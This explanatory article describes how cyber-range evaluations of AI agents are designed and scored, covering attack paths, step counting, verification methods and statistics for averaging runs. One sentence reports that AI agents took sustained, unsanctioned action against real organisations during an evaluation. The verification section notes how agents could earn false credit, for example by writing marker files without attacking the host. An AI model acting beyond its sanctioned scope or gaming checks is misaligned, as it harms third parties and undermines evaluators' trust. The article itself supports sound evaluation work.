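# Multi-step cyber-range evaluations of AI systems: how step-completion scores are built and how to read them

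## What is a cyber range, and why are AI models tested in one?

A cyber range is a simulated network of several computers on which people or AI systems can carry out attacks without affecting anyone's real machines. AI evaluators use ranges to measure how much of a network intrusion a model can complete by itself, and they often report the result as a number of steps. In April 2026, for example, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated company network. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed 22 of 32 steps on average, and later models have gone further.

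The 22 is an average over ten attempts, three of which reached the last of the 32 steps. The model used software that let it act on a computer, and it could process only a limited amount of text. AISI gave it access to the network at the start, and nobody was defending the network. The people who built the range defined the 32 steps.

### Agents, scaffolds, tokens and runs

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It becomes an AI agent when somebody connects it to tools and gives it a task that takes many actions. If you ask which computers in an office run a web server, a chatbot can explain how to find out, while an agent built on the same model runs the search, reads the results and uses them to choose its next action.

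The software that makes this possible is the scaffold, which AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes as an external structure around the model. In a simple version, the model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and adds the output to the model's next input, and the cycle repeats. A more elaborate scaffold might also keep a file of notes, so that the model can still use a password in the tenth hour that it found in the first. A score on a range therefore measures the combined performance of the model and the scaffold.

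Models process text in tokens. A short English word is usually one token, and a long one may be several. Evaluators cap the number of tokens an agent may use, and call this cap the token budget. AISI has allowed 100 million tokens for an attempt at a range, and 2.5 million for an attempt at one of the small tasks it uses to compare models over time. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI gave the price of a 100-million-token attempt with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as roughly $85.

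A run is one independent attempt at the whole range. Two runs with the same model can reach very different steps, so evaluators do several. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, on the same 32-step network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, but in one of its ten runs it completed the entire attack.

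### Capture-the-flag tasks and ranges

Before cyber ranges, evaluators usually tested AI models with capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks, a format borrowed from hacking competitions. Each task is a self-contained security puzzle in which the author protects a short string of text, the flag, with flawed security. Whoever exploits the flaw can read the flag and submit it as proof. One puzzle might be a message encrypted with a flawed cipher, and another might be a small website that shows visitors a page it should keep private. Scoring is easy because the submitted string is either right or wrong.

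AISI has 96 such narrow tasks in fields such as cryptography, web security and reverse engineering (working out what a program does from the finished program alone). It sorts them into four levels of difficulty. The lowest is for people with a technical background but little security experience, and the highest typically requires at least ten years of professional security experience.

A range puts many weaknesses into one network and makes them depend on each other. AISI and CAISI define cyber ranges in the same words, as simulated networks of hosts (computers), services and vulnerabilities "arranged into sequential attack chains". For example, a range could simulate the network of a fictional firm, with a dozen staff computers, a file server and a database of customer records. The agent starts with a connection to the outer part of the network and has to gain control of the database by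 exploiting several weaknesses in sequence, because no single one leads there directly.

Both CTF tasks and cyber ranges can use flags, which can cause confusion. One of AISI's earlier ranges had nine flags along the route, each at the end of its own sequence of actions. OpenAI has described another AISI test in which the prompt cast the agents as security experts in a capture-the-flag exercise. They had to compromise three connected simulated environments and retrieve one final flag. The prompt listed which networks were in scope and which systems were not. This test is a range because its parts depend on each other. An agent in a range often needs a password or foothold from one step to complete the next, whereas failing one task in a CTF set has no effect on the others.

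How well a cyber range protects real machines depends on how well the evaluators isolate it. In 2026, AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation.

### The course of a network intrusion

Most intrusions into a company network follow broadly similar steps, and range designers copy them. The attacker starts with reconnaissance, which means finding out which machines exist, what each one does, and which ones respond to an unknown computer.

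A credential is anything a computer accepts as proof of identity, such as a password or a cryptographic key. An attacker who holds an employee's credentials can do whatever that employee is allowed to do, and the network is unlikely to block it.

Once the attacker has credentials, it uses them to move from one machine to another, which is called lateral movement. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, stresses in *CyScenarioBench* that this takes a lot of judgment. The attacker must work out which credentials work on which machines, and when to move on or explore the current machine further.

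The last phase is reaching the objective, which may be a particular file or control of the whole network. In Zero Energy, a range that AISI made public in December 2026, the agents had to gain administrative control of a fictional company's research section, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

In practice, an attack may repeat these phases several times before it reaches its goal, because each new machine gives the attacker a new place to look around from and may hold credentials for the next one. AISI's ranges start with the attacker already having access to the network, so they leave out how a real attacker would get in, for instance by deceiving an employee. Irregular's scenarios include some of this earlier stage, with simulated employees who respond to attempts at deception.

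### Why evaluators added ranges to CTF tasks

The tests have grown longer as the models have improved. AISI began in 2023 by questioning models in chat, then moved to capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks and later built ranges. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* describes a similar progression across the field, from multiple-choice questions to competition puzzles to multi-stage scenarios.

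One reason was that models that did well on single tasks did badly on sequences. In April 2025, Hack The Box, a security training company, held a contest between AI and human teams. The AI teams solved 19 of 20 easy, one-step challenges and kept pace with 403 human teams on them, but humans far outperformed them on the final multi-step challenges. *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (Help Net Security, 2025) gives the company's own account, released with the launch of a range it wanted to sell. AISI found a similar pattern in its own tests that year. The best models completed half of its apprentice-level tasks, and one model solved expert-level tasks for the first time. On the nine-flag range, models increasingly managed the easiest of the first three flags, but success on the second and third stayed low.

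Some simple arithmetic shows why a long chain is hard. Suppose an agent succeeds at any given step with probability 0.95, gets one try at each, and the steps are independent. The chance that it completes all 32 is

0.95³² ≈ 0.19,

or about one in five. At 0.90 per step the chance drops to about 3%. Real agents can try again after a failure, which improves the odds, and an early mistake can spoil several later steps, which worsens them. The sum is only an illustration, but it does show that a high success rate on separate tasks is no guarantee of a finished attack.

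A long sequence also requires skills that a short puzzle rarely needs. The agent has to plan, because at most points it has several possible moves and some lead nowhere. It has to keep track of which machines it has already searched and which passwords worked where. It also has to recover from its own errors. If it changes a setting and cuts the connection it was relying on, it must notice and fix the problem, whereas a weaker agent would carry on as though it were still connected. Irregular records failures of this kind in its scenarios, including dead-end plans, wrong choices at a branch, and moves that the state of the network makes impossible.

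Irregular's later results suggest that longer tests detect differences that short ones miss. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On single network-attack tasks the two were close, at 100% and 94%, but on multi-stage scenarios GPT-6 Astra succeeded 59% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 27%. This contrast can't be attributed to planning and memory alone. Some of it is a ceiling effect, since a score of 94% leaves a successor little room to improve, and the individual steps in the scenarios may also be harder than the single tasks.

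Rising scores on existing tests were another reason to build harder ones. No model could complete AISI's expert-level CTF tasks before April 2025, and a year later Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time. Once most models of interest can solve most of the tasks in a test, it no longer distinguishes between them.

Ranges have not replaced CTF tasks, and one of their drawbacks is that there are few of them. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), AISI estimated its long-run trends from the narrow tasks because it had only two ranges. AISI later compared GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, with older closed models. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on the narrow tasks but only the earlier Claude Opus 4.5 on the ranges. AISI treated the range comparison as weaker evidence because it rested on fewer tests.

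When an agent stalls on a range, it is also hard to tell why from the score alone. The agent may have lacked the security skill for one step, or it may have lost track of what it was doing in a long operation, and the step count is the same either way. A CTF task is a better test of whether a model has a given skill, so the two kinds of test are best used together.

### Who builds and runs the tests

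Most of the public step counts come from AISI. The British government set it up in 2023 to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and by late 2025 it had studied more than 30 leading systems. CAISI, its American counterpart, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It has published assessments of Chinese models in particular, including an earlier Kimi model, and it worked with AISI on the Kimi K3 test.

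SpecterOps, a US security company, does much of the construction. Its staff also carry out this sort of attack for clients who want to test their defences. AISI has credited SpecterOps with expertise in designing and building the ranges used in AISI's research on multi-step attacks, and the company also helped to build Zero Energy. It sells ranges to governments and AI developers, and *Cyber Ranges for AI*, a SpecterOps sales page, describes long attack chains as an area where current models struggle. That claim is out of date, since two OpenAI models solved Zero Energy in every completed run.

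Irregular has its own suites of single tasks and multi-stage scenarios, which OpenAI and Anthropic use to assess their models. It keeps the scenarios private so that no model can learn them in advance. This is a sensible precaution, but it also prevents outsiders from rerunning the tests to check the scores.

The developers run tests too. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.2-Codex has sections on CTF tasks, a cyber range, and Irregular's external evaluations. Universities contribute benchmarks that evaluators run alongside the ranges. Carnegie Mellon University developed ExploitBench, which CAISI and AISI also used on Kimi K3. It measures how far a model gets in turning a known flaw in browser software into a working attack. Like a range, it gives credit for partial progress, but it has no network to cross.

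### What decisions the results inform

Developers can use range results to help decide how tightly to restrict a model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal rulebook for dangerous capabilities, has a "High" level for cyber. According to SC Media's *OpenAI lays out its plan for major advances in AI cybersecurity features*, a model reaches this level if it could help scale up cyber operations by automating them from end to end, or if it could automate the discovery and exploitation of significant vulnerabilities. Range tests are most relevant to the first criterion. OpenAI uses them alongside CTF tasks and other benchmarks to assess models under the framework. Such assessments can have considerable consequences. In August 2026, OpenAI introduced stricter security controls for its more capable models and paused internal work on GPT-6 Astra that did not yet meet them.

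Governments use the results to judge how quickly they and the organisations they advise need to prepare. In Britain, AISI measures capability, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the national authority on computer security, turns the findings into advice for businesses. After the Zero Energy test, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided. He also warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any well-hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team.

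## How do evaluators build an attack path and divide it into steps?

AISI's 32-step range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 hosts across four subnets, which are sections with controlled traffic between them. The agent starts with no credentials and has to reach a protected database. To get there, it has to find vulnerabilities, steal credentials and move from host to host, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. AISI built the range with SpecterOps and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

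The designers had to decide all of this, and also where each step ends and how to tell that an agent has completed it. Two papers show how much these decisions matter. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) presents eight ranges that security experts at Fudan University helped to build. *RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,148 ranges, each with a three-step attack path, that AI agents assembled from existing vulnerable programs.

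### Choosing the objective and the starting point

Evaluators choose the objective first because it determines what counts as a finished attack. In The Last Ones, the objective is the database. Cooling Tower, another AISI range, models an attack on an industrial control system, meaning the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps and valves. Its path has only 7 steps.

Evaluators choose an objective based on the harm they are worried about. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (2025), a talk on the institute's plans, Ghanem said AISI began commissioning its own tasks because it had a better idea of the risks it wanted to model than the organisers of public hacking contests did. He also wanted ranges to measure the effects of an attack, not only whether an agent had found a hidden string. An industrial range, for example, could imitate a piece of control hardware and test whether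 the agent can influence it.

Some designers base their scenarios on real attacks. Irregular analyses incidents, identifies the decisions the attacker made and the conditions at the time, and builds a new environment around them. SpecterOps draws its scenarios from attacks its staff have carried out for clients.

The designers also need to decide where the agent starts. Ghanem said AISI started its agents inside the network because there are many ways to get in, and AISI was interested in what an agent could do afterwards.

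The information an agent gets at the start can greatly change its results. Jiang and colleagues tested Kimi K3 on the same ranges with three amounts of information. It finished 15.4% of them when given only the objective and the address of the first host, and 20.1% when given a map of the network as well. When the researchers also listed the vulnerable programs, their published flaws and the credentials it needed, it finished 55.7%. Some of the last gain may come from memory, since the models' training data could have included descriptions of the published flaws.

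Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The model completed 31.7% of their network tasks with no hints, 32.5% with a map and 46.3% with details of the weaknesses. Evaluators therefore need to report what the agent was told along with its score, even when the network and the steps are identical.

### Laying out the network

The network layout forces an agent to attack in stages. If every host can reach every other host, an agent can scan the whole network at once and go straight for the database. Ghanem described most CTF tasks as flat in this way, with a few containers (lightweight isolated environments that share one operating system) that can all reach each other.

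A range designer can instead put the database in a subnet that only one or two hosts can reach, so the agent has to take control of one of those hosts first. In Liu and colleagues' ranges, each network has three to seven subnets, and only selected hosts connect one subnet to another.

AISI chose virtual machines over containers for its ranges. Virtual machines are complete simulated computers, and AISI planned to run them on its own servers. Ghanem's reasons included that virtual machines can run Windows as well as Linux and that they give designers close control over how hosts connect. Containers remain common elsewhere, and both 2026 papers use them.

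Most hosts in a realistic network are useless to an attacker, and designers reproduce this with decoys. The eight ranges built by Liu and colleagues contain 156 hosts, of which 43 are on the planned attack path and 113 are decoys or supporting machines. The agents spent many actions on hosts with no exploitable weakness, where an experienced human tester would have moved on sooner.

Jiang and colleagues measured the effect of these extra hosts by placing each attack path, unchanged, in four networks with about 7, 12, 31 and 50 visible hosts. Kimi K3 completed 60.8% of the smallest networks and 50.2% of the largest, and its typical number of tool calls (commands and other actions) rose from 104 to 177. The other three models' completion rates fell by about the same number of percentage points. All of these paths have three steps, so ranges with equal step counts can still differ in difficulty.

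### Planting weaknesses and linking them

A weakness can be a published flaw in real software, a badly chosen setting, or a password left in a file. Published flaws are realistic and easy to obtain, but a model may already know how to exploit them. For this reason, Irregular builds its environments from scratch and avoids material from published competitions.

The difficult part is linking the weaknesses so that each one yields what the next one needs. Suppose the first flaw lets an attacker read files on a host, while exploiting the second requires running commands on that host. Both flaws are real, but they do not form a path. Jiang and colleagues call this relationship a capability dependency. In simplified notation, let Σ be everything the attacker has gained so far, P(a) what step a requires, and G(a) what it yields. The attacker can take step a only if

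P(a) ⊆ Σ,

that is, if everything the step requires is already in Σ. After the step succeeds, Σ grows to Σ ∪ G(a). A planned path is a sequence in which every step meets this condition when its turn comes.

A path that satisfies the condition on paper can still fail once someone builds it. An attack that worked on an isolated program may need a tool that the compromised host lacks or a connection that a firewall blocks. Jiang and colleagues call these runtime dependencies, and some appear only when the whole network is running.

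One group of evaluators had agents attack 239 vulnerable programs one at a time to find out what an attacker needs to exploit each flaw and what they gain from it. After each attack, the agents tested what they could do, such as read files, run commands or reach other parts of the network. Software then matched these results to assemble complete paths.

The researchers compared this method with cruder ones, using 200 proposed ranges for each. When they combined flaws at random, an agent could complete 4% of the ranges from beginning to end. Matching the published descriptions of the flaws raised this to 13.5%, and matching tested capabilities raised it to 43.5%. Also accounting for known runtime dependencies raised it to 60%.

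Nearly all the networks started up correctly, whichever build method was used. Of the 200 ranges built with the best method, 190 passed the checks that every host and program was running. But an agent with instructions for each attack completed only 89 of those 190 on its first attempt, and 31 more after diagnosis and another try. The other 70 passed the checks but had no demonstrated path to the objective. If evaluators used a range like this, every model would stall at the broken link, and the score would look like a limit on the models' ability.

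Automatic assembly also works poorly when information links the steps. Ghanem gave the example of a document in one part of a network that reveals the layout of another. He thought a designer has to plan the whole range for such clues to fit together, and that tools that combine ready-made weaknesses tend to lose this overall planning.

One of Liu and colleagues' ranges has a path of this kind. The agent must take over a company wiki, find credentials there for the firm's code repository, and read another application's source code in that repository to find a flaw. Agents took over the wiki but did not search it properly, so they missed the rest of the path.

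### Dividing the path into steps

Attacks don't divide naturally into steps, so the designers decide what counts as one, and their choice determines the total number of steps. They could count "take over the file server" as one step or as four: find the server, identify its weakness, gain access and obtain administrator rights.

The step total for a task can vary widely depending on what evaluators count. *AutoPenBench* (Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues, 2024) set agents 33 tasks, most involving a single vulnerable system, and counted the route through each task in three ways. The first count was the smallest number of commands in one efficient solution. The second was the number of command milestones, which are specific results such as logging in to the target. The third was the number of stage milestones, which are broader phases such as gaining entry.

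| Task | Commands in an efficient solution | Command milestones | Stage milestones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a remote-login service | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Exploit a weak password | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Attack a database through an update request | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| Exploit a published web-server flaw from 2021 | 19 | 13 | 6 |

The database task takes twice as many commands as the weak-password task, yet it has the same number of command milestones and fewer stages. The choice of unit also affects a failed attempt's score. Gioacchini and colleagues define the progress rate as the number of command milestones an agent has reached divided by the total. In the weak-password task, an agent that logs in and then gets stuck has reached 4 of 8 command milestones, a progress rate of 50%, but only 2 of 6 stages, or 33%.

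The newer ranges differ just as much. Jiang and colleagues place one hidden objective in each of three network layers, so their paths have three steps. Liu and colleagues count the hosts an agent has taken over, and their planned paths include three to six hosts. The Last Ones has 32 steps but only about 20 hosts, so a step there can't always mean taking over another host. Completing half of one range is therefore not the same achievement as completing half of another.

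Smaller steps let evaluators see more precisely where an agent failed. If a path has only three steps, one for each host, an agent that has taken over the second host and found the password for the third gets the same score as one that stalled immediately after the second. But each additional step needs its own check, and an agent that uses a slightly different method may skip the step. Small steps can also vary widely in difficulty, and a plain count treats them all alike. Evaluators could instead weight steps by the estimated time each would take a human.

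Evaluators can also use the same milestones for every target. *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (2025) proposes eleven that cover a typical attack and applies them to 120 vulnerable containers. They include obtaining a method of exploiting a flaw and discovering a way to gain higher privileges. General milestones make targets easier to compare, but they describe any particular attack less precisely than steps written for it. AISI similarly marks significant milestones in The Last Ones as horizontal lines on its charts of completed steps.

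The order of the steps also matters, because if a model gets stuck on a hard early step, evaluators can't tell whether it could complete the later ones. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower and got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network. GPT-5.5 later got stuck in the same part. AISI pointed out that the result did not necessarily mean Mythos Preview was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

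AISI later tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in only 3 of 10, even though Cooling Tower has fewer steps. Evaluators could test the later steps of a range separately by starting the agent partway along the path with the access it would have gained by then. SpecterOps lets its customers focus on individual obstacles as well as complete scenarios.

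### Chains and trees

A chain is a list of steps in a fixed order. The Decoder and AISI present The Last Ones as a chain, and every path that Jiang and colleagues tested was also a chain. In a real network, the attacker usually has some choice, and designers can record this in an attack tree, a diagram with the objective at the root and the ways of reaching it as branches.

For example, suppose a fictional firm's database requires a password and accepts connections only from an administrator's computer. The password is in a file on the file server, but a manager has also saved it in a note. The designers could write the path as a list:

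1. Take over a staff computer.
2. Find the password on the file server.
3. Take over an administrator's computer.
4. Open the database.

An agent that reads the manager's note can open the database without accessing the file server. If the evaluators apply the list literally, the agent scores 3 out of 4 even though it completed the attack.

In an attack tree, "open the database" might require both the password and access to an administrator's computer. The agent can get the password through either of two branches. If the evaluators score "has the password" instead of "found the password on the file server", the agent gets full credit whichever branch it uses.

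The tree contains information that the list lacks. It records the preconditions of each action, so the evaluators know that opening the database from a staff computer can't work. It shows that the file and the note are alternatives. It also shows which actions depend on others. The agent can find the password and take over the administrator's computer in either order, although the list makes it look as if the password must come first.

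*Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* describes eleven milestones that have no single fixed order. Some have to follow others, but a tester can look for a route to new hosts while trying to gain higher privileges, and may find credentials at any stage.

Irregular builds CyScenarioBench around attack trees. The designers label the points in each tree with the capabilities an attacker needs and the conditions in the environment. The benchmark has three levels. A task tests one skill, a path is a sequence along one branch of the tree, and a campaign is a full attack with several possible routes. A path is therefore very similar to a chain, except that the designers know which decisions they left out.

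Evaluators can compare an agent's actions against a tree to identify the wrong turns and impossible moves that Irregular records, while a chain mostly shows where the agent stopped. Irregular acknowledges that its tools for tracking errors over a long attack are still coarse, so a detailed tree doesn't guarantee detailed measurements.

A tree takes work to design and has no obvious total number of steps. Irregular lists high design complexity as a limitation of its campaigns. One route may need four actions and another six, so an agent that has completed three may be one step from the end or only halfway there. Evaluators have to count satisfied requirements, measure the shortest remaining distance, or report only whether the attack succeeded. Irregular's published figures for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol are success rates.

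A chain easily gives a score such as 22 of 32 steps, which makes it useful for tracking models over time. A tree is better for finding out what a model can't do. Jiang and colleagues designed their format to represent branching and merging paths, but they report results only for chains. Even a tree contains only the alternatives its designers thought of, so an agent may still find a route that isn't in it.

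### Checking whether a step is complete

Every step must be checked, usually in one of three main ways: the agent submits a flag, a test examines the system's state, or a judge reads the run's transcript. Each method can count a step as complete when it wasn't, or miss a step that the agent completed.

#### Submitted flags

Evaluators can hide a flag at the end of each step in a range, as CTF designers hide one behind a task's vulnerability. Ghanem points out that checking for the flag, by itself, shows only success or failure.

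If only a submitted flag counts, an agent can do nearly all the work and get no credit. It may gain full access to a host but overlook the file with the flag, or read the flag and never submit it. Gioacchini and colleagues treat reading the flag and submitting it as separate milestones, so in the weak-password task, an agent that reads the flag but doesn't submit it still reaches 7 of 8 milestones.

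An agent gets false credit when it obtains the flag without exploiting the intended weakness, for example by finding a copy that the designers accidentally left in a backup anyone can read. Submitting the correct flag shows only that the agent has the string, so the evaluators have to infer how the agent got it.

#### Tests of the system's state

A state test checks for a change that the attack should have caused. Liu and colleagues tell the agent to write a small marker file on each host it takes over, and their verification software regularly checks the hosts for these files. If a task requires administrator rights, the file must be in a directory that only an administrator can write to.

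The test misses a host takeover if the agent does not leave the marker. It also misses progress between hosts, such as finding a valuable password or opening a connection into the next subnet, because these steps don't change anything the software checks for. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may undercount partial progress and valid alternative paths.

The marker check can also give too much credit. An agent could create a marker through the computer that runs the simulation, without attacking the host. The instructions forbid this and state that such markers do not count. A marker also proves only that the agent could write a file in that location, so a flaw that lets an attacker write files but not run commands could, in principle, satisfy the basic test without giving the agent control of the host.

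The same researchers use a stricter version for a separate set of web application tasks with 110 known vulnerabilities. To prove that it can read a database, for instance, the agent has to retrieve a random value that the evaluators placed there. One application may have several flaws of the same type, so the software also compares the web address in the agent's attack with the one in the reference solution. Without this comparison, an agent could exploit an easy flaw and get credit for a harder one.

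The stricter check creates a new way to miss real progress. GPT-5.5 discovered a previously unknown vulnerability in ComfyUI, a popular program for building AI image workflows, but the discovery didn't count toward the main score because it wasn't on the reference list. The researchers had to confirm such findings by hand and report them separately.

#### Judges who read the transcript

A judge, either a person or another AI model, can read the transcript and give an agent credit for progress that leaves no trace on the network, such as correctly recognising a weakness it hasn't exploited yet.

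Gioacchini and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as the judge. They gave it the log of a run and one milestone at a time, and asked it to identify the command that had achieved the milestone, if there was one. Because language models make things up, they let people correct the results. *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* relies on people for the whole comparison, which is presumably more careful but would be slow for a large evaluation. Ghanem found automatic graders useful when there are hundreds or thousands of runs, particularly for summarising where agents get stuck.

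A judge can give false credit by trusting the agent's own account. The transcript may contain the right command and a confident statement that it worked, although the host rejected it. A judge can also miss real progress if the agent uses a method that is unfamiliar or that the milestone's wording doesn't cover. Gioacchini and colleagues wrote their milestones in general terms because most tasks have several correct solutions, yet the first milestone in their published example names a particular scanning program. A judge who took that literally would give no credit to an agent that found the same host with a different tool.

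Designers can combine the methods. A state test is more reliable evidence that an agent controls a host, but a transcript is often the only evidence that it noticed something. Designers can also check the order in which an agent reaches objectives. Jiang and colleagues count the second objective only if the agent has already reached the first, and the third only after both. This excludes objectives that an agent reaches by chance before the earlier ones. The rule does little harm on their ranges because agents can't reach the deeper hosts without the earlier ones, but on a branching network it would penalise agents for reaching objectives in a different, equally valid order.

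### Testing the path and estimating human time

Before evaluators use a range, someone needs to complete the attack and confirm that every check works. The testers should ideally include experts who did not build the range, because designers know what is supposed to happen and can miss broken links in the attack path. Six security experts, each with more than five years of experience, helped build Liu and colleagues' range.

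Jiang and colleagues had more than a thousand ranges, so they needed an automatic test. They gave an agent instructions for each attack and kept a range only if the agent could carry out the complete path. They then audited a random sample of 150 accepted ranges. The planted flaw still behaved as it had originally in 146 of them, and the recorded requirements and results matched what happened in 142.

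This kind of test can reject solvable ranges. When Jiang and colleagues gave 150 rejected ranges to Kimi K3, with the same instructions and budget, it completed 12 of them. The remaining collection therefore leans towards paths that suit the testing agent. A successful test shows only that the planned path works, and the researchers do not claim that it is the only one.

Finally, evaluators estimate how long the attack would take a person. They can get times for public hacking contests from the organisers, who record how quickly contestants solve each puzzle. For a private range, evaluators have to recruit experts and time them, or ask experts for an estimate.

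AISI's figure of 20 hours for The Last Ones is an estimate, and its data on the narrow tasks give some idea of how uncertain such figures are. AISI has timed people on just over a third of those tasks and uses expert estimates for the rest, which it says could be too high or too low. It has only a few timings for the six tasks that take eight hours or more, and other experts might be faster or slower. The longest narrow task takes 12 hours, which is still shorter than The Last Ones.

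An estimate of 20 hours for 32 steps averages about 38 minutes per step, but the steps probably vary in length, so the average can't be used to convert a step count into hours of human work. The estimate also assumes an expert who finishes, and on a hard range some experts would not. SpecterOps offers to compare models with human completion rates, which measure how many people finish a scenario.

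## How is a set of runs turned into an average, and what does the average say?

When a range is ready, evaluators give an agent several runs at it, count the steps it completes in each, and average the counts. If s₁, s₂, …, sₙ are the counts from n runs with the same token budget, then

average step completion = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n.

Suppose an agent makes four runs at a 32-step range and completes 9, 14, 14 and 32 steps. The average is 69 divided by 4, or 17.25 steps, although no run ended near step 17.

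The token budget is part of the definition because evaluators can calculate the average at any point along the runs. AISI plots the average number of steps completed against the number of tokens spent, and a single score is one point on that curve. AISI's *More compute, more capability* warns that a single score does not show how much computation the agent could use before it had to stop.

The number of runs can change along the curve too. In its chart from April 2026, AISI had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens for Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. For three older models it had 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five beyond that, and it marked the change with a vertical line at 10 million. An agent doesn't lose a step it has completed, so the average of a fixed set of runs can't fall as the budget grows. But the curve could drop at the line if the five longer runs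 happened to have completed fewer steps than the rest.

### Steps completed and the furthest step reached

Evaluators can count the steps an agent completed or record the furthest step it reached. On a strict chain, where every step depends on the one before, the two numbers are the same. They differ when an agent skips a step.

Suppose step 11 of a path is to find a password on a file server, and step 12 is to log in with it. An agent that finds the same password in an old email, logs in, and gets as far as step 15 has completed only 14 steps, because it skipped step 11. With a bigger shortcut, such as an emailed password that takes the agent straight from step 10 to step 20, where it gets stuck, the furthest step is 20 and the number completed is 11.

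Evaluators can score a run by the number of steps completed, which better measures how much of the planned work the agent did, or by the furthest step reached, which better measures how close it came to the objective. If they count only completed steps, a successful attack that took a shortcut can score lower than a failed one that followed the planned path to step 31. "Reached step 17 on average" could mean either count, so evaluators need to specify which one a published average uses.

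### From the chance of passing each step to the average

A simple model shows how the average relates to the chance of finishing. Take a strict chain, and let p₁ be the probability that the agent passes step 1. For every later step, let pᵢ be the probability that it passes step i in a run that has got that far. To complete step k, the agent has to pass every step up to and including k, which has probability

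p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ.

Each completed step adds one to the count, so the expected number of steps is the sum of these probabilities over all the steps:

expected steps = p₁ + p₁p₂ + p₁p₂p₃ + … + p₁p₂…p₃₂.

If a path has three steps, and the agent's probabilities of completing each step once it reaches it are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the expected number of steps completed is 0.9 + 0.45 + 0.36 = 1.71. The last term, 0.36, is the probability that the agent finishes the path.

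If all 32 steps have the same probability p, the sum simplifies to p(1 − p³²)/(1 − p). A few values show how it behaves:

| Chance of passing each step | Expected steps, of 32 | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8.7 | 3% |
| 0.95 | 15.3 | 19% |
| 0.98 | 23.3 | 52% |
| 0.99 | 27.2 | 72% |

Small improvements in the success rate at each step greatly increase the chance of finishing. Raising that rate from 0.90 to 0.95 halves the failure rate and makes finishing almost six times as likely. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) point out in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* that a capability can therefore seem to appear suddenly when the error rate at each step has fallen only a little.

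Single runs also vary widely in this model. With a 0.95 chance of success at each step, the expected number of completed steps is 15.3, but only about 2% of runs end with exactly 15. The most common result is a finished attack, at 19%, followed by failure at the first step, at 5%.

The probability pᵢ covers everything the agent does at a step before the run ends, including repeated tries. If a single try works half the time and the agent has enough tokens for two independent tries, it passes the step with probability 0.75. With four tries, the probability is about 0.94. A larger token budget can therefore raise every pᵢ without any change to the model, and late steps may have lower values simply because the agent has fewer tokens left.

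The formula requires the steps to be completed in a fixed order, with none skipped. The steps don't have to be independent, because each pᵢ is the probability of passing step i among runs that have passed all the earlier steps. With a record of every run, evaluators can estimate these probabilities directly. If eight of ten runs reach step 12 and six of those pass it, the estimate for that step is 6/8, or 0.75.

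### How one hard step changes the relation

Evaluators can convert an average into a chance of finishing only if the steps are about equally hard, which they rarely are.

If an agent always passes 31 of a path's 32 steps and passes the remaining one 30% of the time, its chance of finishing is 30% wherever the hard step is, but the average number of steps it completes depends on that step's position. If the hard step is step 2, the agent always completes one step and completes the other 31 in 30% of runs, so the average is 1 + 0.3 × 31 = 10.3 steps. If the hard step is step 31, the average is 30 + 0.3 × 2 = 30.6.

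A hard step can also hide improvement. If no run completes step 10, the average can't exceed 9, and being much better at steps 11 to 32 won't raise a new model's score. If a later model completes step 10 in half its runs, the average may jump by 11 or 12 steps. That looks like broad progress, but the only new skill may be the one step 10 requires.

### Measuring later steps by giving help

Even when no single step is very hard, evaluators learn less about each successive step because fewer runs reach it. If an agent passes each step with probability 0.90, fewer than two runs in ten get through the first 16 steps, so with ten runs an estimate for step 17 rests on only one or two. In 2024, when models failed most long tasks, researchers got around this by helping the agent in two main ways.

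Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024), in *Cybench*, took 40 professional-level CTF tasks from four hacking competitions and divided each into short-answer questions called subtasks. In one task, the questions led the agent from leaked login details to a flaw in the login system and then to the flag. The agent had five actions and one answer for each question, then moved on to the next whether or not its answer was right.

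In a run on that task, GPT-4o wrongly answered the second of the five questions, which asked for the file containing the flaw. The third question named that file, and GPT-4o got the remaining questions right, including the flag, for a subtask score of 4/5. On an unaided chain, an agent that failed the second step would have scored 1/5.

Zhang and colleagues reported three results for each of the eight models they tested: how many tasks it solved without help, how many flags it found when given the questions, and what share of all questions it answered correctly. The table shows the results for four of the models.

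| Model | Tasks solved without help | Flags found with the questions | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% |
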